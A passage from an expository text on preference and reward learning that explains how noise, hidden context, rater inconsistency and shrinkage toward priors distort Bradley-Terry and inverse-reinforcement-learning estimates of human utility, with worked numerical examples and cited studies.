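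Most preference data contain one choice from each of many people. Economists use the term "stochastic choice" both when one person gives different answers to the same question on different occasions and when similar people give different answers to it. *Deliberately Stochastic* warns against confusing the two. Each of the three groups below chooses A 73% of the time, as in the earlier example with noise alone.

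| Group | Choices of A | People who switch when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 73% | 73% | 39% |
| 46% always pick A, and the others pick at random | 73% | 27% |
| 73% always pick A, and 27% always pick B | 73% | 0% |

With a second choice from each person, a learner can tell these groups apart and calculate how much of the variation occurs within people. Let R be the share of people who switch and $\bar p$ the overall share of choices for A. The within-person share of the variance is then

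$$\frac{R}{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

The random share of the variation is 100% in the first group, 68% in the second and zero in the third. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to each group's pooled choices gives the same score difference for all three, although no individual in the third group chooses randomly.

Annotators who compare the outputs of language models often have good reasons to disagree. *Diverging Preferences*, a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, sorts the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories within four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Only the last class clearly consists of mistakes. Two annotators may interpret an underspecified request differently, or one may prefer a style that the other dislikes. The paper also reports that standard reward models tend to favour one response heavily even when annotators are divided,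 so they fail to distinguish a response that everybody preferred from one that only a majority preferred.

Several answers can also be good enough at once. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 20 participants in Malaysia could mark more than one response to a prompt as acceptable. With three annotators per prompt, 79% of the 107 prompts had more than one response that a majority supported. The sample is small and comes from one country, but the finding resembles Gerasimou's gift card result. Forcing people to pick one option can create apparent conflict where they would have accepted either.

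### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the model as input. If the model receives only prompts and answers, hidden context includes the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the annotator followed, and momentary lapses of judgement. The term therefore covers both legitimate differences and errors.

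Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the students have high incomes, and that mentioning the grant lowers each high-income student's utility by 1 and raises each low-income student's by 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 1.2. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so a Bradley-Terry model scores mentioning it 1.39 lower than leaving it out. Each student chose correctly for themselves, yet the model ranks the option with lower average utility first, because comparisons record which option a person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

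Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two options, fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank the options in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. In this setting, an option's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other options. The proof requires every pair to come up equally often and every option to have its own free score.

The reason lies in a property of the fitted model from the previous section: it predicts as many wins for each option as the option actually had. Write F for the logistic function and P(a, b) for the share of comparisons in which a beats b. For every option a, the best fit then satisfies

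$$\sum_b F(s_a - s_b) = \sum_b P(a,b)$$

Counting each option as half a win against itself adds the same amount to both sides. The left side is now one and the same function for every option, evaluated at that option's score, and it rises as the score rises. An option therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins in total. (The authors also add a small penalty on large scores, which does not change the order.)

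A second example, with two groups of annotators, shows what can go wrong. The annotators compare a brief answer (A), a detailed answer (B), and a clumsier version of B (C). Sixty percent like brevity and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% want detail and rank them B, C, A. Everyone judges consistently and without error.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
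|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B, detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C, detailed but clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. B leads because it beats C easily. If the developers had left out C, A would have come first with a lead of 0.41. The ranking of A and B depends on which other answers the developers sample, even when people's preferences stay the same.

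Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores still rank options by average utility if the effects of hidden context on different options are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution. Random-utility models make roughly the same assumptions about noise. Disagreement between groups usually violates these assumptions, because a group that cares about the Pell Grant cares about some answers much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

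A learner can still look for signs of hidden context. In one study, researchers trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of possible utilities instead of one number. Some annotators had judged how helpful the answers were, and others how harmless. In one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variance in estimated utility with the helpfulness data and 77% with the harmlessness data. When the researchers combined the two sets without labels showing which was which, the figure fell to 53%. The wider spread of possible utilities for each answer correctly signalled that information was missing, but random mistakes or differences in taste could produce a similar spread.

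### How often do raters agree with themselves?

Researchers would need raters to judge the same output twice to find out how much of the disagreement in such data is random, but the most widely used datasets rarely include repeat ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, therefore used PRISM and PluriHarms, in which they could find the same person rating identical or similar material. They argue that "measurement validity is logically prior to preference aggregation", meaning that researchers should check whether people's answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

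In PRISM, where people score model responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if people who rated many such pairs were much more consistent than people who rated few, so the median may be based on very few pairs per person.

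In PluriHarms, annotators rate how harmful a prompt is. When an annotator rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded request for much the same thing. These percentages come from 281 observations but only three pairs of prompts, so one unusual pair could change them considerably. They also measure something slightly different from self-agreement, because a person may react to a particular wording the same way every time, and that reaction could belong in b.

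Some inconsistent answers may have no preference behind them, and survey researchers call these non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues see the same thing in PRISM, where one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to an identical item, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that the rater had constructed on the spot. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on their judgement of whether the content gave a person anything to have a preference about.

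If a non-attitude is a pure guess, it moves the choice probability closer to 50% and shrinks the fitted score difference. Guesses that lean one way are a bigger problem. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of this filtering, but the analysis reports them as the gap between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.5 points.

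The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a shared average. But part of the pattern may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so annotators who give high ratings would appear more consistent even if everyone's judgements were equally noisy. The annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Whether removing them would improve the reward model is unknown.

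*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that changes within a rater might also fail to average out because stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction over a long period. The paper presents this as an untested hypothesis and includes a plan to test it.

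## Can random noise produce a systematic bias?

Random noise can cause some of the bias b in the sum V + b + e. People whose impressions are unreliable have good reason to discount them, and discounting pulls every estimate towards what they expected beforehand. The sum still holds under any one set of conditions, but b changes whenever the amount of noise does.

### Shrinkage towards a prior

Suppose a diner expects the values of dishes to follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Statisticians call this expectation a prior. Reading the menu gives the diner a signal, s = V + n, where n is random with mean zero and variance ν². The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is a weighted average of the signal and the prior mean:

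$$\text{estimate} = \lambda s + (1-\lambda)\mu, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

The weight λ is close to 1 when the signal is precise and falls towards 0 as the noise grows. Over many occasions n averages zero, so the average estimate is λV + (1 − λ)μ. Subtracting V gives the bias, and the rest of the variation is noise:

$$b = (1-\lambda)(\mu - V), \qquad e = \lambda n$$

In the table below, μ is 4. The diner knows dishes B and D well but has never tried A or C.

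| Dish | True utility V | λ | Average estimate | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unfamiliar | 10 | 0.5 | 7 | −3 |
| B, familiar | 9 | 0.9 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| C, unfamiliar | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| D, familiar | 2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | +0.2 |

A is better than B by 1, but on average the diner perceives B as better by 1.5. If σ is 3, the diner picks A only 20% of the time. The error reverses for the two poor dishes, where the diner usually picks C because its faults are harder to see.

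A diner who trusted the raw signals would do better on the first pair, picking A 62% of the time, but trusting them is still a bad policy in general. Across all dishes as hard to judge as A, the raw signals have a mean squared error of 9, compared with 4.5 for the shrunken estimates. Shrinkage does badly on A because A is much better than the average dish.

If both dishes were equally hard to judge, shrinkage would not change the choice, because the dish with the higher signal would also have the higher estimate. Shrinkage matters when the noise differs between the options, or when the chooser compares an estimate with something known exactly, such as a price.

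Shrinkage also makes consistency a poor measure of accuracy. The variance of e is λ²ν², which rises with ν at first but falls once ν exceeds σ, because the chooser gives the signal less and less weight. With σ = 3, the variance of e is 0.81 both for a chooser with λ = 0.9 and for one with λ = 0.1. If they judged dish A repeatedly, their estimates would vary equally, but the first would underrate the dish by 0.6 on average and the second by 5.4.

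### Risk aversion from imprecise numbers

People often turn down small gambles with better than fair odds. Economists usually explain caution about money by the fact that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, but this effect is tiny over a few dollars. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if the effect were strong enough to explain why people refuse small gambles, it would also make them refuse extremely favourable large ones.

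Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, offer shrinkage as the explanation. They assume that people judge sums of money with the same rough sense of size that they use to guess the number of dots in a picture. Errors in such guesses grow in proportion to the number, as if the brain stored its logarithm plus noise of a constant size. (They don't expect anyone to choose $20 over $22 by mistake, since simple counting settles that question.)

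In their model, a person can take a certain amount C or a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. The person wants to maximise expected winnings but has only noisy signals of ln X and ln C, which shrink towards the same prior mean. The probability p is known exactly and doesn't shrink. The prize therefore seems a smaller multiple of the certain amount than it is, and the person chooses the gamble with probability

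$$P(\text{gamble}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(X/C) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(1/p)}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ and ν now refer to the logarithms. The noise ν enters twice. In the denominator it makes choices more random, and through λ it raises the prize that the person requires. Suppose the alternative to a 58% chance of winning is a certain $10. A fair prize would be $17.24. With λ = 0.8 the person accepts half the time only when the prize reaches $19.76, and with λ = 0.5 only when it reaches $29.73.

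Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 Columbia University students, who each made several hundred choices between a guaranteed amount and a 58% chance of a larger one. The guaranteed amounts ran from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prizes were between one and four times as large. The researchers avoided round numbers to discourage exact arithmetic and repeated the problems in random order. As the model predicts, the probability of gambling depended almost entirely on the ratio of the two amounts, though the curve for the largest guaranteed amount was somewhat flatter than the others.

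The researchers then compared their model with random-utility models that also had two free parameters, one for risk aversion and one for the size of an added random term. Their model fitted both the estimation data and held-out data better. The evidence favoured it over the closest competitor by a factor of more than 10²⁶, assuming that one of the models was true.

A more distinctive prediction is that people with noisier choices should be more risk averse. Standard models don't predict this, because they set randomness and risk aversion independently. Khaw and colleagues found the relationship among 19 participants, after excluding one whose choices did not fit the ratio rule. They estimated both measures from the same fitted curve, so fitting errors could create some of the correlation. A 2018 replication by Garcia and colleagues is more convincing, because they predicted both measures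 from a separate task in which the same people compared quantities.

The same formula predicts that people seek risk when the amounts are losses, because they underestimate how many times larger a large loss is than a small one. It can therefore explain a well-known framing effect, in which people switch from the safe option to the gamble when an experimenter describes the same final outcomes as losses instead of gains.

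### Asking people how sure they are

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) looked for the same pattern in a wider range of tasks. They define cognitive uncertainty as a person's doubt about which decision is best for them. In one experiment, 500 online participants stated how much various lotteries were worth to them. Each lottery paid between $15 and $25 with a probability from 1% to 99%. Participants then said how certain they were that their true valuation lay within 50 cents of their answer. They expressed some doubt about 83% of their valuations.

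Uncertain participants responded less to the probabilities. A regression on all the valuations gives the following averages for a lottery that pays $20:

| Chance of winning | Expected winnings | Valuation with no stated doubt | Valuation with 50% stated doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 | $5.40 | $7.24 |
| 90% | $18 | $17.08 | $13.56 |

Doubtful participants tended to value the long shot more, and the near-certain win less, than other participants did. A learner given only the long-shot valuations would infer that doubtful participants liked risk, while one given only the near-certain-win valuations would infer that they disliked it.

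In another experiment, participants saw balls drawn from one of two bags and estimated how likely it was that the balls came from each bag. Their estimates were again closer to 50% when they were less sure of their answers. The same was true when participants forecast the stock market. Enke and Graeber model all three tasks with the shrinkage formula, replacing the prior mean with an intermediate "default" answer.

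These correlations don't prove that noise causes the bias, so Enke and Graeber also made the problems harder. Some participants saw a probability as an expression such as (7×6/2 − 11)%, which equals 10%. Cognitive uncertainty rose by 45% in the lottery task and 48% in the task with the bags, and answers moved closer to the middle. A model with a fixed distortion of probabilities cannot explain this, because writing 10% as an expression doesn't change the probability.

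Stated doubt is an imperfect measure of noise. When participants valued the same lottery twice, their stated doubt correlated at only 0.27 with the difference between their answers. Doubt also doesn't explain all the compression. In the regression, a one-point rise in the chance of winning raises the valuation by only 0.73 points even when participants report no doubt. The median answers in these cases look much more accurate, so a minority of participants who were confident but wrong may account for part of the remaining compression.

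Impatience may have a similar explanation. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2021) argue that people who find a choice between earlier and later rewards complex treat different delays as partly alike, which can make them look very impatient. They found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient, which is some evidence that these people did not regard their first answer as a firm preference.

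### Overconfidence and underconfidence from the same errors

Noise can also produce what look like two opposite biases. Psychologists who compared people's probability judgements with the correct probabilities generally found underconfidence, because the judgements were not extreme enough. Those who instead looked at all the times people said "90%" often found overconfidence, because the events happened less than 90% of the time. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that accurate underlying judgements plus random error can produce both results.

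For example, suppose a forecaster judges 300 events, of which 100 have a true probability of 90%, 100 of 50% and 100 of 10%. The forecaster can give only these three answers and sometimes misses by one step:

| True probability | Says 90% | Says 50% | Says 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 events | 20 events | 0 |
| 50% | 20 events | 60 events | 20 events |
| 10% | 0 | 20 events | 80 events |

The forecaster's average answer for the events in the top row is 82%, which makes the forecaster look underconfident. But the events in the "Says 90%" column have an average true probability of 82%, so the same forecaster also looks overconfident.

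The underconfidence is a bias in the sense used here, because errors can only move the answers in the top row down. The overconfidence comes from how the analyst sorts the data, because selecting the most extreme answers also selects those with the largest errors in that direction.

Shrinkage also affects how people compare themselves with others. In *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their own performance on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others, and that both errors reverse on easy tasks. Suppose everyone scores 20 on a hard test after expecting scores around 50. Someone with fairly good information about their own score (λ = 0.8) will estimate it at 26. With poorer information about other people (λ = 0.5), they will estimate the others' scores at 35. They therefore overestimate their own score by 6 points but still believe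 they are below average.

### When attention is costly

In the examples so far, the chooser takes the noise as given. In models of rational inattention, the chooser decides how much to find out, and information has a cost. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive a version of the logit formula from this assumption:

$$P(i) = \frac{P^0_i \exp(V_i/\kappa)}{\sum_j P^0_j \exp(V_j/\kappa)}$$

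κ is the cost of a unit of information, and P⁰ᵢ is how often the person takes option i, averaged over all the situations they consider possible. The total cost is κ times the average of ln(P(i)/P⁰ᵢ), which measures how closely choices track the actual values. At the best strategy, shifting a little probability from one option to another brings no net gain, so Vᵢ − κ ln(P(i)/P⁰ᵢ) is the same for every option. Solving for P(i) gives the formula.

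If the options look alike beforehand, the P⁰ terms cancel and, as Matějka and McKay note, the standard logit model remains, with 1/κ in the place of β. Otherwise, the log odds of choosing A over B are

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{V_A - V_B}{\kappa} + \ln\frac{P^0_A}{P^0_B}$$

Let A be better by 1, κ be 1, and the person usually take B, so that P⁰ is 20% for A and 80% for B. The person then picks A only 40% of the time, exactly as if they overvalued B by 1.39. This apparent misperception equals κ ln 4, so it would shrink in proportion if information became cheaper and P⁰ stayed the same. (P⁰ would normally move as well, since it depends on how much the person finds out.)

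The formula also handles the second bicycle in Debreu's example better than standard logit does. A person who knows that two options are duplicates treats them as one, so adding a bicycle in another colour doesn't make that person less likely to choose the pony.

It may not be possible to tell from choices alone whether attention influenced them. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for any one prior, a rational-inattention model with a suitable information cost can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model that adds a random term to utility. To tell the two kinds of model apart, an experimenter would have to change people's prior beliefs.

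### How an added random term can misorder people

Noise can lead an analyst to draw the wrong conclusions about people's preferences even when it doesn't mislead the people choosing. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018), showed that standard random-utility models can rank people incorrectly by risk aversion.

A person can choose between a certain $4 and a gamble that pays $10 or $2 with equal probability. A common utility function for money is x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means more risk aversion. The table uses this function and a logit model with β = 40.

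| γ | Certain amount worth as much as the gamble | Chance of taking the certain $4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.33 | 88% |
| 5 | $2.38 | 57% |

The person with γ = 5 values the gamble less but chooses it more often. A higher γ shrinks the utility differences between these amounts, but the noise in utility stays the same size, so the choices look more random. An analyst who judged risk aversion by the share of safe choices would wrongly conclude that this person is the less risk-averse of the two.

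Apesteguia and Ballester instead make γ itself random, so a person's taste for risk varies from one choice to the next. Khaw and colleagues tried a model of this type on their data, and it fit no better than their own model.

### Which biases noise explains

The strongest experimental evidence for the noise account comes from varying how hard a problem is, but the results are mixed. Several studies found that people became more risk averse when they had to remember a list of letters or numbers while choosing. But Olschewski and colleagues (2018) found that this task made choices more random, with only a small and statistically insignificant increase in risk aversion. Khaw and colleagues reply that this result relies on a random-utility model that fitted their own data poorly. The misordering problem is a separate reason to be careful with such estimates, but it doesn't make the study evidence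 for Khaw and colleagues' theory.

A rival explanation is that perception is compressed but not noisy. Schley and Peters (2014) found more risk aversion in people who were less accurate at placing numbers on a scale, and proposed that these people perceive every large amount as smaller than it is, by the same rule each time. Khaw and colleagues object that this does not explain why risk aversion is linked to random choices, and that people could learn to correct a distortion that followed a fixed rule.

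The account also needs to explain where the prior comes from. Enke and Graeber estimate the default at about 50% for beliefs and 40% for lotteries, but they have no general theory of it. When they tried to lower the default by increasing the number of possible outcomes from two to ten, the results were mixed. They also point out that a person who deliberates with probability λ and otherwise answers at random would produce the same average answers without any prior. Beckmann and colleagues (2026) still use the model for belief updating, where people who have trouble applying Bayes' rule give more weight to their default.

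Even with a known prior, shrinkage can explain only some biases. If the prior is accurate, the bias (1 − λ)(μ − V) averages zero over all the options the chooser might meet, because the underrated good options balance the overrated bad ones. A tendency to overrate a whole class of options therefore needs a wrong prior or some other cause. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, follows from Khaw and colleagues' model only if people have different priors for gains and losses. Shrinkage also does not explain why people are too sure that their estimates are precise, since a chooser who weighted signals correctly would know how uncertain the resulting estimate was. Moore and Healy treat this excessive certainty as a separate form of overconfidence.

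Large stakes are also difficult to explain with noise alone. In a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury, people became more risk averse as real payoffs rose to hundreds of dollars, while a pure ratio rule predicts no change. Khaw and colleagues suggest that ordinary diminishing utility may account for risk aversion at that level. Their later working paper, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), extends the noise account to explain why stakes matter more when people put a dollar value on a lottery than when they choose between two options.

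### Correcting a bias that depends on noise

The diner's errors about A and B add up to 2.5 in favour of B, so a learner could correct for them by adding 2.5 to the perceived difference. But suppose the diner now gets nine independent signals about A instead of one. Averaging them divides the noise variance by nine and raises λ for A from 0.5 to 0.9. The average estimate of A rises from 7 to 9.4, so the diner perceives A as better by 0.9. If the learner still adds 2.5, it will estimate that A is better by 3.4, more than three times the true difference.

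A fixed correction also fails when the options change. Adding 3 to every unfamiliar dish would repair the estimate of A but make the estimate of C worse, since the diner already overrates C. The correction that works for both reverses the shrinkage:

$$V = \mu + \frac{\text{average estimate} - \mu}{\lambda}$$

This gives 10 for A and 1 for C, but the learner needs to know both μ and λ, and λ can differ between people, options and occasions.

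Improving the conditions of choice doesn't require knowing either number. If noise in the signal is causing the bias, clearer descriptions and more time should reduce both, though choices may become less consistent at first if the person had been ignoring a very noisy signal. Collecting more votes doesn't have this effect, because each voter shrinks a noisy signal before voting. With σ = 3, a single choice made after nine looks at A is right 76% of the time, while a majority of 101 choices made after one look each will almost certainly pick B.

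## What does a learner infer when it treats a bias as noise?

In most reward learning, developers don't correct for bias. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to the choices as recorded and treat whatever the scores don't explain as noise. But a systematic misperception usually ends up in the scores, and a system trained to raise those scores can then make the same mistake far more often than the people who supplied the choices.

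### Why the fitted score is V + b

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means minimising its average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each recorded choice. For a single pair of options, let p be the share of comparisons that A actually wins and q the share that the model predicts. The average loss then splits into two parts:

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

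The entropy H(p) depends only on how evenly people's choices divide, so changing the scores cannot reduce it. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which measures how far the prediction q is from the observed share p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that the same split holds for a whole dataset, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The best-fitting scores are therefore those whose predictions come closest to the observed choice probabilities, whatever produced them. If some set of Bradley-Terry scores can match those probabilities exactly, the best fit matches them for every pair that people compared.

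If people act on V + b + e, where e is standard Gumbel noise, their choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula with scores V + b. Those scores make the divergence zero, so a learner with enough data will recover V + b up to an additive constant.

In the running example, A is better by 1, but the chooser overvalues B by 1.5 and picks A 38% of the time. The learner therefore fits a score difference of −0.5 instead of 1. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.2 with 100 comparisons and about 0.02 with 10,000, but the estimate stays wrong by 1.5 however much data of the same kind is added.

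Testing the model on new choices by the same people doesn't reveal the problem either. The fitted model has an average loss of 0.66 on those choices. A model with the true utilities would have a loss of 0.94, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time. A developer who selected models by how well they predict choices would therefore reject the one with the true utilities.

A Bradley-Terry model can fit perfectly even if its scores don't describe anyone's preferences. The same paper shows that the model always fits if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources. Developers can arrange this by having one language model write all the "good" answers and another all the "bad" ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability of writing it to the second's. This score measures whatever distinguishes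 the two models, which may not be quality.

Some biases do not take the form V + b because they depend on which options people see together. Suppose three answers are equally good, but contrast effects lead people to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If every pair comes up equally often, the closest fit gives all three answers the same score, and the bias ends up as unexplained variation. But if people compare A with B much more often than the other pairs, A gets a higher score than B.

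### How random label errors differ

Labels can also be wrong at random, such as when annotators click the wrong button. If each label flips with probability f, the recorded share of choices for A becomes (1 − f)p + f(1 − p). In the running example without bias, a flip rate of 20% lowers A's share from 73% to 64%, and the score difference shrinks from 1 to 0.57. Random flips pull every share towards 50% but cannot push it past that point unless more than half of the labels flip.

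Errors that all run in one direction are more dangerous than random ones. They might arise if annotators who mean to choose A sometimes click B because it appears first on the screen.

| Error added to the running example | Recorded choices of A | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 1.00 |
| 20% of all labels flip | 64% | 0.57 |
| 40% of all labels flip | 55% | 0.19 |
| 20% of the choices of A become B | 58% | 0.34 |
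| 40% of the choices of A become B | 44% | −0.25 |
| The chooser overvalues B by 1.5 | 38% | −0.50 |

One-way errors reverse the order once they affect about 32% of the choices of A.

Random flips also preserve the ranking of more than two options if every pair comes up equally often. They change each option's average win rate from w to f + (1 − 2f)w, which leaves the order the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores follow that order.

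Random label flips, unlike an overvaluation, worsen the fit of a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose three options have true utilities 1 apart. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the estimated gap between neighbours shrinks to 0.57, so a model fitted to those two gaps predicts that the best option beats the worst 76% of the time. In the flipped data it wins only 73% of the time, because flips compress large differences more than small ones. A learner that checks its model's fit could therefore detect the flips, which do little harm, but miss the overvaluation, which the model fits perfectly.

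Some systematic errors are harmless. If annotators overrate formal language but all the answers to a prompt are equally formal, the error cancels in every comparison. If they exaggerate every difference by the same factor, the gaps between scores grow but the ranking stays the same. An experimenter who tests a reward model with either error will find that its rankings hardly change, but can infer little from this about errors that favour one answer over another.

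### Learning rewards from behaviour

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner watches a sequence of actions, such as someone driving or playing a game. To infer the person's reward function, which assigns a value to each thing that can happen, the learner needs a model of the planner, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, with V replaced by the total reward the person can expect after each action.

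Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from this model are harmless when data are unlimited. If the learner only needs the best policy, meaning the best rule for acting in every situation, then assuming Boltzmann rationality gives the right answer exactly when the person has a nonzero chance of taking every action and takes the best action more often than any other. In the running example, a chooser who overvalues B by 0.5 meets this condition because they still pick A 62% of the time, but a chooser who overvalues B by 1.5 does not.

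The learner may also need to rank all the other policies, for instance because the best one turns out to be impossible. It then needs the right distances between rewards, which determine whether a risky plan is better than a safe one. Skalse and Abate prove that the only error a learner using the Boltzmann model can make and still rank the policies correctly is a wrong value of β, the rationality parameter, which describes how noisy the person's choices are.

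These results treat the learned reward as either correct or incorrect. A more practical question is whether a nearly correct model of people produces a nearly correct reward.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, for any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, there can be a person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as one likes in every situation, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest value possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. When actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, a sharp spike at a few exact values barely affects the overall behaviour, but the learner observes only those values.

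Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived, and they prove a reassuring result under a further assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards everywhere as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Informally, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

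$$\text{expected squared reward error} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence between person and model}$$

In the running example, a learner that assumes no bias has a divergence of 0.27 from the chooser who overvalues B by 1.5. If the reward difference must lie between −0.5 and 1, c is about 0.2, so the bound allows a squared error of up to 2.8. The actual squared error is 1.5², or 2.25, so the theorem holds. But it guarantees a small error only when the learner's model of people is already close to the truth.

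The experiments support this. In grid worlds, the researchers gave a simulated person a false belief about how often moves go astray, or made the person short-sighted. Small differences between the person and the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also collected play from ten people in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the learner's model from near-perfect play to something closer to how people actually played, the error in the inferred position fell. This is encouraging, but the "person" in this test was a program that imitated the pooled play of all ten people, and the reward had only one unknown number.

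### Does a slightly wrong model matter?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards at a distance of 0.5 are almost unrelated. If a learner is wrong by even a tiny amount about a person's discount rate (the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay), the reward it infers is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions affect the world.

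Even such a small error can matter. Suppose a person values the next step's reward at 0.90 of the present one, and receives a reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. After discounting, the two cancel, so the person behaves as if neither existed. At a discount rate of 0.91, the same visit would be worth −10. A learner that assumes 0.91 therefore misjudges the person's willingness to enter the room, and the error has no limit because the reward and penalty could be any size.

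Real reward functions may seldom contain huge values that cancel so neatly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such reward functions in advance could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward function is not among them.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| When two rewards count as close | Their parameters are numerically close | They rank policies in nearly the same way |
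| Which rewards the result covers | Rewards that the data determine uniquely | In the main results, every possible reward |
| Extra assumption about people | Strong log-concavity | None for the results on discounting and dynamics |
| Conclusion | Better models of people lead to better rewards | Even a slightly wrong model carries no guarantee |

The two papers are consistent because they measure error differently. Suppose A is better than B by only 0.02, so the chooser picks it 50.5% of the time. If a small bias changes this to 49.5%, the learner infers −0.02. The numerical error is tiny, but the ranking has flipped, so the ranking measure gives the largest possible distance. For someone choosing between the two options once, the numerical measure is closer to what matters, since the wrong choice is only 0.02 worse.

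The pessimistic paper's objection to strong log-concavity is fair, because the condition is hard to verify for real people, and Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation task that violates it. The pessimistic paper's theorems rule out guarantees but don't show that large errors are common. Together, the two papers' results suggest that improving a model of people usually improves the inferred reward, but that nobody can promise this for an arbitrary task. Neither paper's theorems guarantee accurate inference for a learner that ignores a large bias, such as an overvaluation of 1.5.

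In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner that treated these people as Boltzmann-rational often did worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

The running example shows that inference can leave a learner further from the truth than when it started. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between A being better by 1 and B being better by 1. It assumes no bias and then sees 38 choices of A and 62 of B. Each choice multiplies the odds by e in favour of the chosen option, so the learner ends up with odds of e²⁴, or about 26 billion to one, that B is better, although A is.

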